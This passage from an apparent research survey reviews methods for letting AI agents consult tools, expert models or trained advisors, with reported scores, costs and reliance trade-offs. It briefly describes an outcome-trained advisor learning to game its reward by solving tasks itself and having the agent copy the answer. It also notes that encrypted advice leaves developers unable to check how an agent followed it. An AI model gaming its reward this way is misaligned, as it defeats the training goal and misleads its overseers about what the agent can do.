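The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter model on about 370 search questions that it had answered correctly without tools at least once in five tries before training. It called a tool on 38.6% of them and answered 87.0% correctly, while the best comparison model called a tool on 82.6% and answered 77.2% correctly. On questions that required help, the 7-billion-parameter model called a tool 97.8% of the time. The credit formula may not explain the whole difference, because CARL also replaces raw search results with the model's notes.

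The trained model scored almost the same as before on general tests taken without tools, but those tests don't include multi-step search questions, which made up most of its training.

Kumar and colleagues also forced the models to call a tool on 200 questions they could answer alone, then replaced the output.

| Tool output | Correct, 7B model | Correct, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal search results | 85.5% | 77.5% |
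| Nothing | 83.0% | 74.0% |
| A passage about something else | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| Garbled text | 78.0% | 69.5% |

The models mostly fell back on their own knowledge. But garbled or irrelevant text is easy to recognise as useless, and models are much more likely to adopt a wrong answer that looks plausible. The experiment didn't include plausible wrong answers, which are the mistakes a good expert would usually make.

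When an agent can consult an expert, CARL should discourage pointless consultations, but it would not keep the agent practicing tasks that it could learn to do alone. Suppose an agent asks for advice on half of its attempts at a task and succeeds 80% of the time with advice and 20% without. Before the agent decides whether to ask, an accurate critic would estimate its chance of success at 0.5. Asking would then score +0.3 on average and working alone −0.3, even if practice could eventually make the agent very good at the task.

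### A tool that helps early and then falls out of use

An agent can also give up a tool without any penalty and still benefit from having had it. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, trained a vision model to answer questions about the three-dimensional layout of a photograph, such as which of two objects a man is facing. Earlier training had taught the model to zoom in on parts of the image. It scored 54.5% before the new training, and early in that training it zoomed in on about 20% of attempts.

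| Training | Attempts using the tool at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned throughout | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Exploration bonus | about 3% | 62.9% |
| Exploration bonus, tool banned throughout | 0% | 57.8% |

The exploration bonus rewards the model for varying its choice of words, but only when that choice has become too predictable. With the bonus, the model also looked at a wider range of places in each image. It had almost stopped zooming in by the end of training, yet it did much better than a model with the same bonus and no zoom tool. Applying the bonus for only the first 60 steps gave nearly the same accuracy, 62.5%.

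Kim and colleagues compare the tool to scaffolding, which builders remove once a structure can stand. The models could still use the tool in the final test, so the test doesn't quite measure solo ability. But if a model zooms in on 3% of attempts, removing the tool can lower its accuracy by at most about 3 points. If the models zoomed in as rarely in the test as at the end of training, tool use can't explain the 5.1-point difference between the two models with the exploration bonus, though it could explain the 1.1-point difference between ordinary training and training with the tool banned. The evidence for scaffolding therefore comes mainly from the runs with the exploration bonus.

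Rewarding tool use directly made the model zoom in on every attempt but raised accuracy by only 0.7 points over ordinary training. On a separate test of depth perception, that model's score fell from 77.6% before training to 74.5%, while the model trained with the exploration bonus rose to 78.8%. This is further evidence that a high rate of using help is a poor target for training.

The finding may not apply to expert models. Zooming in gives the model more to reason about, while an expert can simply provide the answer. An agent that explores different ways of getting answers from an expert might learn much less about solving the task.

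### Learning to ask short questions on a budget

In *Learning to Ask*, Kim, Li and Lee (2026) used an expert model as the helper, but to save money rather than to make the agent independent. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to consult one with 35 billion, at most once per problem, in mathematics and programming. The larger model receives only the smaller model's question. Before training, one model sent the question "What is the cost of the pen?" for a problem about buying stationery, without including the price given in the problem.

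Training had three stages:

1. **Whether to ask.** The small model first attempted each problem 16 times alone. If it succeeded 12 times or fewer, the researchers marked the problem as needing help. The model then earned a reward for asking on those problems and for not asking on the rest. Correct answers earned nothing at this stage.
2. **How to ask.** A second small model learned to write the questions. It earned a reward only if another model judged the question complete, the reply stayed within a length limit, and the final answer was correct.
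3. **How to use the reply.** The first model trained with the whole system. Up to the moment it asked, the reward depended mainly on whether it should be asking, with a small bonus for a correct final answer. After that, only the final answer counted.

After the first stage, the model asked for help on about 20% of problems in an easier mathematics test and 85% of AIME problems. Before training, it had tended to ask more on easier problems. The third stage cut requests by 35% to 40% on easy mathematics problems but by only about 3% on the hardest, with little change in accuracy.

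On programming tasks, the trained model nearly always wrote a candidate program before asking for help, although no reward required this. It therefore practised writing programs even on the tasks where it asked. A tight length limit usually led the question-writer to ask about one part of the problem, while a generous one more often led it to hand the expert the whole task. A tight limit might therefore leave the agent more to practise, though nobody has tested that.

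The first stage could work against solo ability. A model earns a reward for asking the expert even on a problem it solves in 12 of 16 attempts. The markings are also based on what the model could do before training, not on what it could learn. Kim and colleagues measure accuracy with the expert available, so their results can't show whether this training reduced the model's solo ability.

### How the methods compare

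| Method | Helper | Test of solo ability after training | Control trained without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAPO | Larger model | Yes | Yes |
| *AdaTIR* | Code tool | Yes, but the prompt still offered the tool | No |
| CARL | Search and code tools | Yes, on general tests | No |
| *Diversity Over Frequency* | Zoom tool | Nearly: tool available but rarely used | Yes |
| *Learning to Ask* | Larger model | None reported | No |

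Only EAPO combines an expert model, a solo test and a control trained without help, and it withdrew the expert almost immediately. The closest evidence on experts that stay available comes from Jiang and colleagues' coding agent and Huang and colleagues' small models, which did well alone but took very little help during their tasks. An agent that consults a strong expert on most of its training tasks would get far less solo practice than any of these, and none of these studies measured how well such an agent performs alone.

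## Consulting an advisor when the agent's weights stay fixed

A developer can let an agent consult a stronger model without training the agent. This protects the agent's own ability from erosion, but the system can still depend heavily on the advisor. Some companies sell products that work this way, and researchers have begun to train the advisor instead of the agent.

### How Anthropic's advisor tool works

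In Anthropic's advisor tool, a consultation runs as follows:

1. The executor calls the tool, without writing a question.
2. The server sends the advisor the whole transcript, including the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and all results so far.
3. The advisor writes a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long. It has no tools, so it can't open a file or run a test.
4. The server discards the advisor's reasoning and adds only the advice to the executor's context.
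5. The executor continues, and takes every action itself.

The advisor has to be at least as capable as the executor. Developers can cap the number of calls in a turn, which is the executor's work between two messages from the user. When the executor reaches the cap, it gets an error and continues alone. To limit calls over a whole conversation, developers have to count them and remove the advisor tool at the limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has no such cap. According to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, its users can only ask for more or fewer consultations in their instructions.

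Some advisors, such as Claude Opus 5.5, return encrypted advice that only the executor, not the developer, can read. *Advisor* (Avilla, 2026) describes an agent that designed a refund service for a payments company. The agent consulted its advisor once, which cost $0.07 of the session's $0.21, and then listed seven changes it had made in response. Because the advice was hidden, nobody outside could check the list against it. A developer who wants to measure how well an agent follows advice needs an advisor whose advice is readable, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Either kind of advisor works for comparing runs with and without advice.

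### When to ask and how much weight to give the reply

For coding agents, Anthropic suggests instructions that lead to two or three consultations per task. The executor should first explore the task, for example by finding and reading the relevant files, and then consult the advisor before it writes anything or settles on an interpretation. It should consult again when it is stuck, is considering a different approach, or believes it has finished. Before that final consultation, it should save its work in case the session ends before the advisor responds.

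In the company's own tests, the best time to consult the advisor depended on the executor and the task. A reminder sent before the second step to executors that hadn't yet consulted the advisor raised Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 percentage points. It made no measurable difference for Sonnet models and slightly lowered the pass rate of Opus models. On tasks where the executor would normally have waited until at least its seventh step, the early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the advisor had too little information.

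A stricter instruction required the agent to consult the advisor before its first edit, however small. This raised Haiku's pass rate on a coding test by about 7.5 points but lowered its score on a web-research test by about 4 points. Reinforcement learning can instil the same ask-first behaviour, but when the behaviour comes from an instruction, a developer can remove it by deleting that paragraph.

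Anthropic also tells executors to give the advice serious weight, but to adapt if a recommended step fails when tried or if a source such as a file contradicts a specific claim. It adds that "a passing self-test is not evidence the advice is wrong", because the test may not check for the problem the advisor raised.

Taken literally, that instruction goes too far, because a passed test is some evidence against the advice. Suppose the advisor warns that the booking program will show wrong times in summer, and the agent now puts the chance of a real fault at 80%. The agent runs a test that would miss such a fault 40% of the time, and the test passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a fault falls to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.20), or about 62%, which is still too high to justify ignoring the advice. As a practical rule, the instruction is sensible when tests are weak, and it addresses the failure seen with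 ARIA, whose executor often ignored late warnings. But it could make an overly deferential executor more likely to accept a mistaken warning, and Anthropic's reported pass rates don't separate good advice from bad.

When the executor's evidence conflicts with the advice, Anthropic recommends that the executor consult the advisor again and state the conflict. This gives the advisor a chance to account for evidence it underweighted. But the second reply comes from the same model, so it isn't an independent check.

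### Scores and costs reported by Anthropic

All the figures in this table are the company's own.

| Executor and advisor | Test | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual (software repair) | 2.7 points above Sonnet alone | 11.9% below Sonnet alone |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.6 | BrowseComp (web research) | 41.2%, against 19.7% for Haiku alone | 85% below Sonnet alone |
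| Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 | SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | About 92% of Fable's score alone | 63% of Fable's cost alone |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's launch announcement in April 2026. In the first, Sonnet could reason at length before acting when it ran alone. The run with an advisor turned that feature off and added Anthropic's suggested instructions, so the lower cost may come partly from Sonnet reasoning less. In the second row, Haiku with an advisor had a low cost but still scored 29% below Sonnet alone.

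The third row comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, which also reports that Sonnet consulted Fable about once per task. The row compares the pair with Fable alone, so it shows what a customer gives up by not running Fable throughout, but not what the advice added. If Sonnet 5 alone reached 85% of Fable's score, the advice would have added only 7 percentage points. Anthropic advises customers to test the executor alone, the executor with the advisor, and the advisor alone. The first two results give the reliance gap, which Anthropic notes shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's.

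### What went wrong at Cognition

Cognition's experience suggests that a weak executor limits what even a good advisor can do. The company released its small coding model SWE-1.5 in October 2025 and paired it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Yan, the pairing kept the small model's speed and low cost but closed only a small part of the gap in quality, mainly because SWE-1.5 was poor at judging when to ask for help and what to ask.

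With Anthropic's tool, the executor still has to choose when to consult the advisor, though not what to ask. Haiku improved after a simple reminder, which suggests that a small model can miss good moments to ask.

Cognition also had to improve how the advisor replied to the executor. Results were better when the advisor could comment on anything important in the transcript, not only on what the executor had asked. An executor that has misunderstood its task tends to ask about the wrong thing, so an advisor that answers only the question may not correct the misunderstanding.

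Consultation worked well when both models were strong. Cognition ran Claude and GPT models together in its product and saw gains on the hardest problems. Yan says the decision to consult depended on which model was better at a particular job, such as debugging or writing tests, rather than on whether the problem was too hard. These are the company's own observations, and Yan gives no scores.

SWE-1.6, a later model, is good enough to begin benefiting from consultation, though not yet as much as Cognition wants. The company regards the remaining weakness as a training problem and plans to train future models with these exchanges in mind. That training will change the models' weights, so consulting a stronger model could again erode their own problem-solving skills or keep them from learning new ones.

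### What the system depends on

When the weights are fixed, dependence is a property of the whole system, because its results depend on the advisor being available and giving good advice. If Haiku lost its advisor on one in ten BrowseComp tasks and did as well on those as it does alone, its overall score would fall from 41.2% to about 39%.

If Anthropic's server refuses a particular pairing of models, Claude Code resends the request without the advisor and shows no error, so a user may not notice that the session is continuing without advice. The advisor can also change while the user's settings stay the same. A user who selects "opus" gets the current default version of Opus, which Anthropic says advances with new releases of Claude Code. A new version will usually be better, but an executor's instructions may suit the old one. Developers can prevent unexpected version changes by naming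 an exact version, and can detect missing advice by logging whether each consultation succeeded.

Agents that share an advisor can also share its mistakes. Suppose 100 agents face the same design decision, and each, working alone, has an independent 10% chance of getting it wrong. About ten will be wrong, and the chance that more than 20 are is below 0.1%. Now suppose they all follow one advisor that is wrong on 5% of such decisions and gives every agent the same answer. On average only five agents will be wrong, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 will be.

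Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. Advice varies with the transcript, and executors built on the same model share some mistakes even without an advisor. But the example shows why a higher average score can come with a greater risk of widespread failure. For the same reason, an agent that reviews another's work offers less protection if both consult the same advisor.

Cognition's code-review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes written by its coding agent, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. Yan reports that review works best when the reviewer starts without the coding agent's transcript and has to work backwards from the code. An advisor that reads the whole transcript gains the context it needs for a plan, but it may also adopt the executor's wrong assumptions. A final check by a model that sees only the finished work could catch some of the mistakes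 the advisor and executor share.

### Training the advisor instead of the agent

If the agent's weights can't or shouldn't change, a developer can train a model to advise it. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this for agents available only as an online service. Their advisor, which is smaller than the agent, reads the task and writes advice. The agent acts on the advice, and the agent's result determines the advisor's reward. GRPO then updates only the advisor.

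The researchers varied the timing of the advice by task. For translation, the advisor wrote its advice before the agent began. For tax calculations, the agent made a first attempt, the advisor commented on it, and the agent revised it. For software repair, the advisor gave advice every five steps. The researchers trained each advisor with a cheap agent, then used that advisor with a more capable agent without further training.

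| Task | Cheap agent alone | With untrained advisor | With trained advisor | Stronger agent alone | Stronger agent with the same trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, correct answers | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Translation from Kalamang, similarity to a reference | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Software repair, average steps | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 31.7 | 26.3 |

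GPT-5, the stronger agent in that row, evidently knew most of what the advisor had learned about Kalamang, a language with very few speakers. On software repair, the aim was to use fewer steps. The untrained advisor achieved that by lowering the share of tasks solved from 61.2% to 52.6%, while the trained one kept it at 61.2%. The paper's summary gives 24.6% as the advisor's reduction in steps for the stronger agent, Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure fits the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reduction for Gemini 3 Pro works out to 17%. The test sets were small, with 25 tax problems, 50 translations and 49 software tasks.

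The advisor's weights store what the system learns in this way. In another experiment, the advisor learned individual readers' unstated preferences, such as how long they liked reviews to be. The agent that wrote the reviews never learned them, so without the advisor it would go back to guessing. The arrangement also protects what the agent already knows. Agents with advisors trained for other purposes did as well on a mathematics test as they did alone.

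Training the agent directly still works better when its weights are available. Asawa and colleagues compared the two approaches on Kalamang with an agent of 7 billion parameters and an advisor of 3 billion. The agent scored 31.2 before training, 39.0 with a trained advisor and 42.4 after direct training. The advisor therefore provided about 70% of the gain from direct training, but the agent would lose all of that improvement if the advisor were removed.

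### Advice scored by what happens next

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, train an advisor to help in the middle of a task. They call their method Caddie, and each round of training has four steps:

1. The agent starts a task, and the training program pauses it at a randomly chosen step.
2. The advisor writes 16 alternative pieces of advice for that moment.
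3. The agent continues from the same point 16 times, once with each piece of advice.
4. The program compares the final results and makes the more successful advice more likely. The agent's weights don't change.

This turns branching from a way to measure advice into a way to train an advisor, with the same practical costs.

The agent and the advisor both started as copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. In testing, the agent decided when to consult the advisor, up to three times per task. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the agent solved 21.6% alone and 46.9% with the trained advisor. An untrained copy of the advisor raised its score only to 23.3%, and the larger Kimi K3, also untrained as an advisor, raised it to 29.1%. Kimi K3 solves 38.6% of these questions by itself, so a model can be much better than the agent at a task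 and still not advise it very well.

The researchers also trained the agent directly on the same questions, and then trained a new advisor for the improved agent. Their results show whether the ability is in the agent or the advisor in each case.

| System on MuSiQue | With its advisor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, trained advisor | 46.9% | 21.6% |
| Agent trained directly, no advisor | – | 49.7% |
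| Agent trained directly, then an advisor trained for it | 63.6% | 49.7% |

The first two systems score about the same in normal use, but if the advisor fails, the first loses more than half its score while the second's score doesn't change. The third scores highest and keeps everything the agent learned by itself. The researchers trained the agent before introducing an advisor, so it didn't miss any learning by relying on one.

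A trained advisor can also help agents it wasn't trained with. The one trained with the small Qwen model raised Kimi K3's score from 38.6% to 51.0%. Transfer to new kinds of task was less reliable. An advisor trained on a version of MuSiQue that uses Wikipedia raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on simulated retail customer service from 50.3% to 58.1%. The advisor trained on supplied passages lowered the same agent's score on a web-research test from 48.8% to 44.5%, though that difference could be due to chance.

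The advice that helps an agent most depends on its weaknesses. On web research, the small agent tended to stop searching too early and gained most from suggestions about what to search for next. The larger agent tended to keep searching after it had enough evidence, and gained most from advice to stop and answer. An advisor that suits one agent may therefore distract the agent that replaces it.

This kind of training can also teach the advisor to do the agent's work. If a task needs no tools and fits in a single reply, as a mathematics problem may, the advisor can maximise its reward by solving the task and having the agent copy the answer. Polezhaev and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for tasks that require the agent to interact with its surroundings.

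### Keeping a record of which advisors are right

An agent with fixed weights can still learn how far to trust its advisors if a separate program keeps a record of their accuracy. In *BaRe-Mem*, Feng, Huang and Poria (2026) built such a program for an agent with six advisors. For each question, it estimates the probability that each advisor's answer is right, and does the same for the agent's own answer. All the estimates start at 50%. When the program learns which answers were correct, it updates its estimates using Bayesian regression, a method that makes smaller adjustments as evidence accumulates.

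The estimates depend on the question as well as the advisor, so the program can learn that one advisor is good at science and poor at logic. It tells questions apart using the agent's internal activity while the agent reads them. It then reduces the agent's attention to the less reliable answers, or makes the agent ignore all the advice.

The choice between advice and working alone depends on four quantities:

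- *T* is the reliability of the most trustworthy advisor on this question.
- *κ* is the agent's chance of success alone.
- *ρ* is its chance of success when it has trustworthy advice.
- *δ* is how much unreliable advice lowers its chance of success.

The expected success rate with advice is

*Tρ* + (1 − *T*)(*κ* − *δ*).

Advice is worth using when this is at least *κ*. If *δ* is positive and *ρ* is greater than *κ*, that means *T* must reach the threshold

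*T*\* = *δ* / (*ρ* + *δ* − *κ*).

For example, if the agent succeeds 90% of the time with trustworthy advice and unreliable advice lowers its success rate by 20 points, the threshold rises with the agent's own ability as follows.

| Agent's chance of success alone | Reliability the best advisor needs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 88% | 91% |

This is the earlier rule for when a suggested answer helps, in different symbols. The program improves on it by learning the quantities from experience and applying the rule separately to each question.

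To test this, the researchers replaced a growing share of the advisors' answers with fluent but wrong ones. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the harder of two task groups, which included science questions and complex reasoning.

| Share of advice replaced | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Agent that always reads the advice | 69.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
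| Agent with BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| Questions on which BaRe-Mem used advice | 90% | 76% | 21% |

The agent with BaRe-Mem stayed above its solo accuracy throughout. A second model, Phi-4, showed the same pattern. The agent needed the option to work alone, because a version that could only choose among advisors eventually fell below the agent's solo accuracy. On easier tasks, such as school mathematics, wrong advice did little damage even to an agent that always read it, and the agent with BaRe-Mem kept using advice on about 85% of questions.

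Checking the answers to fewer than 1% of the questions, about 170 in all, gave the program enough feedback for clear gains. But for long agent tasks, even a few reliable judgments about individual pieces of advice may be hard to get.

BaRe-Mem doesn't reduce the cost of consulting, because its estimates depend partly on the content of the advisors' answers, and it must obtain those answers before it can discard them. It also needs access to the agent's internal activity, so it can't work with agents that developers can reach only through an online service. Because its update gives old and new results equal weight, its estimates would adjust slowly if, after a long run of good advice, a provider replaced the model behind an advisor with a worse one.
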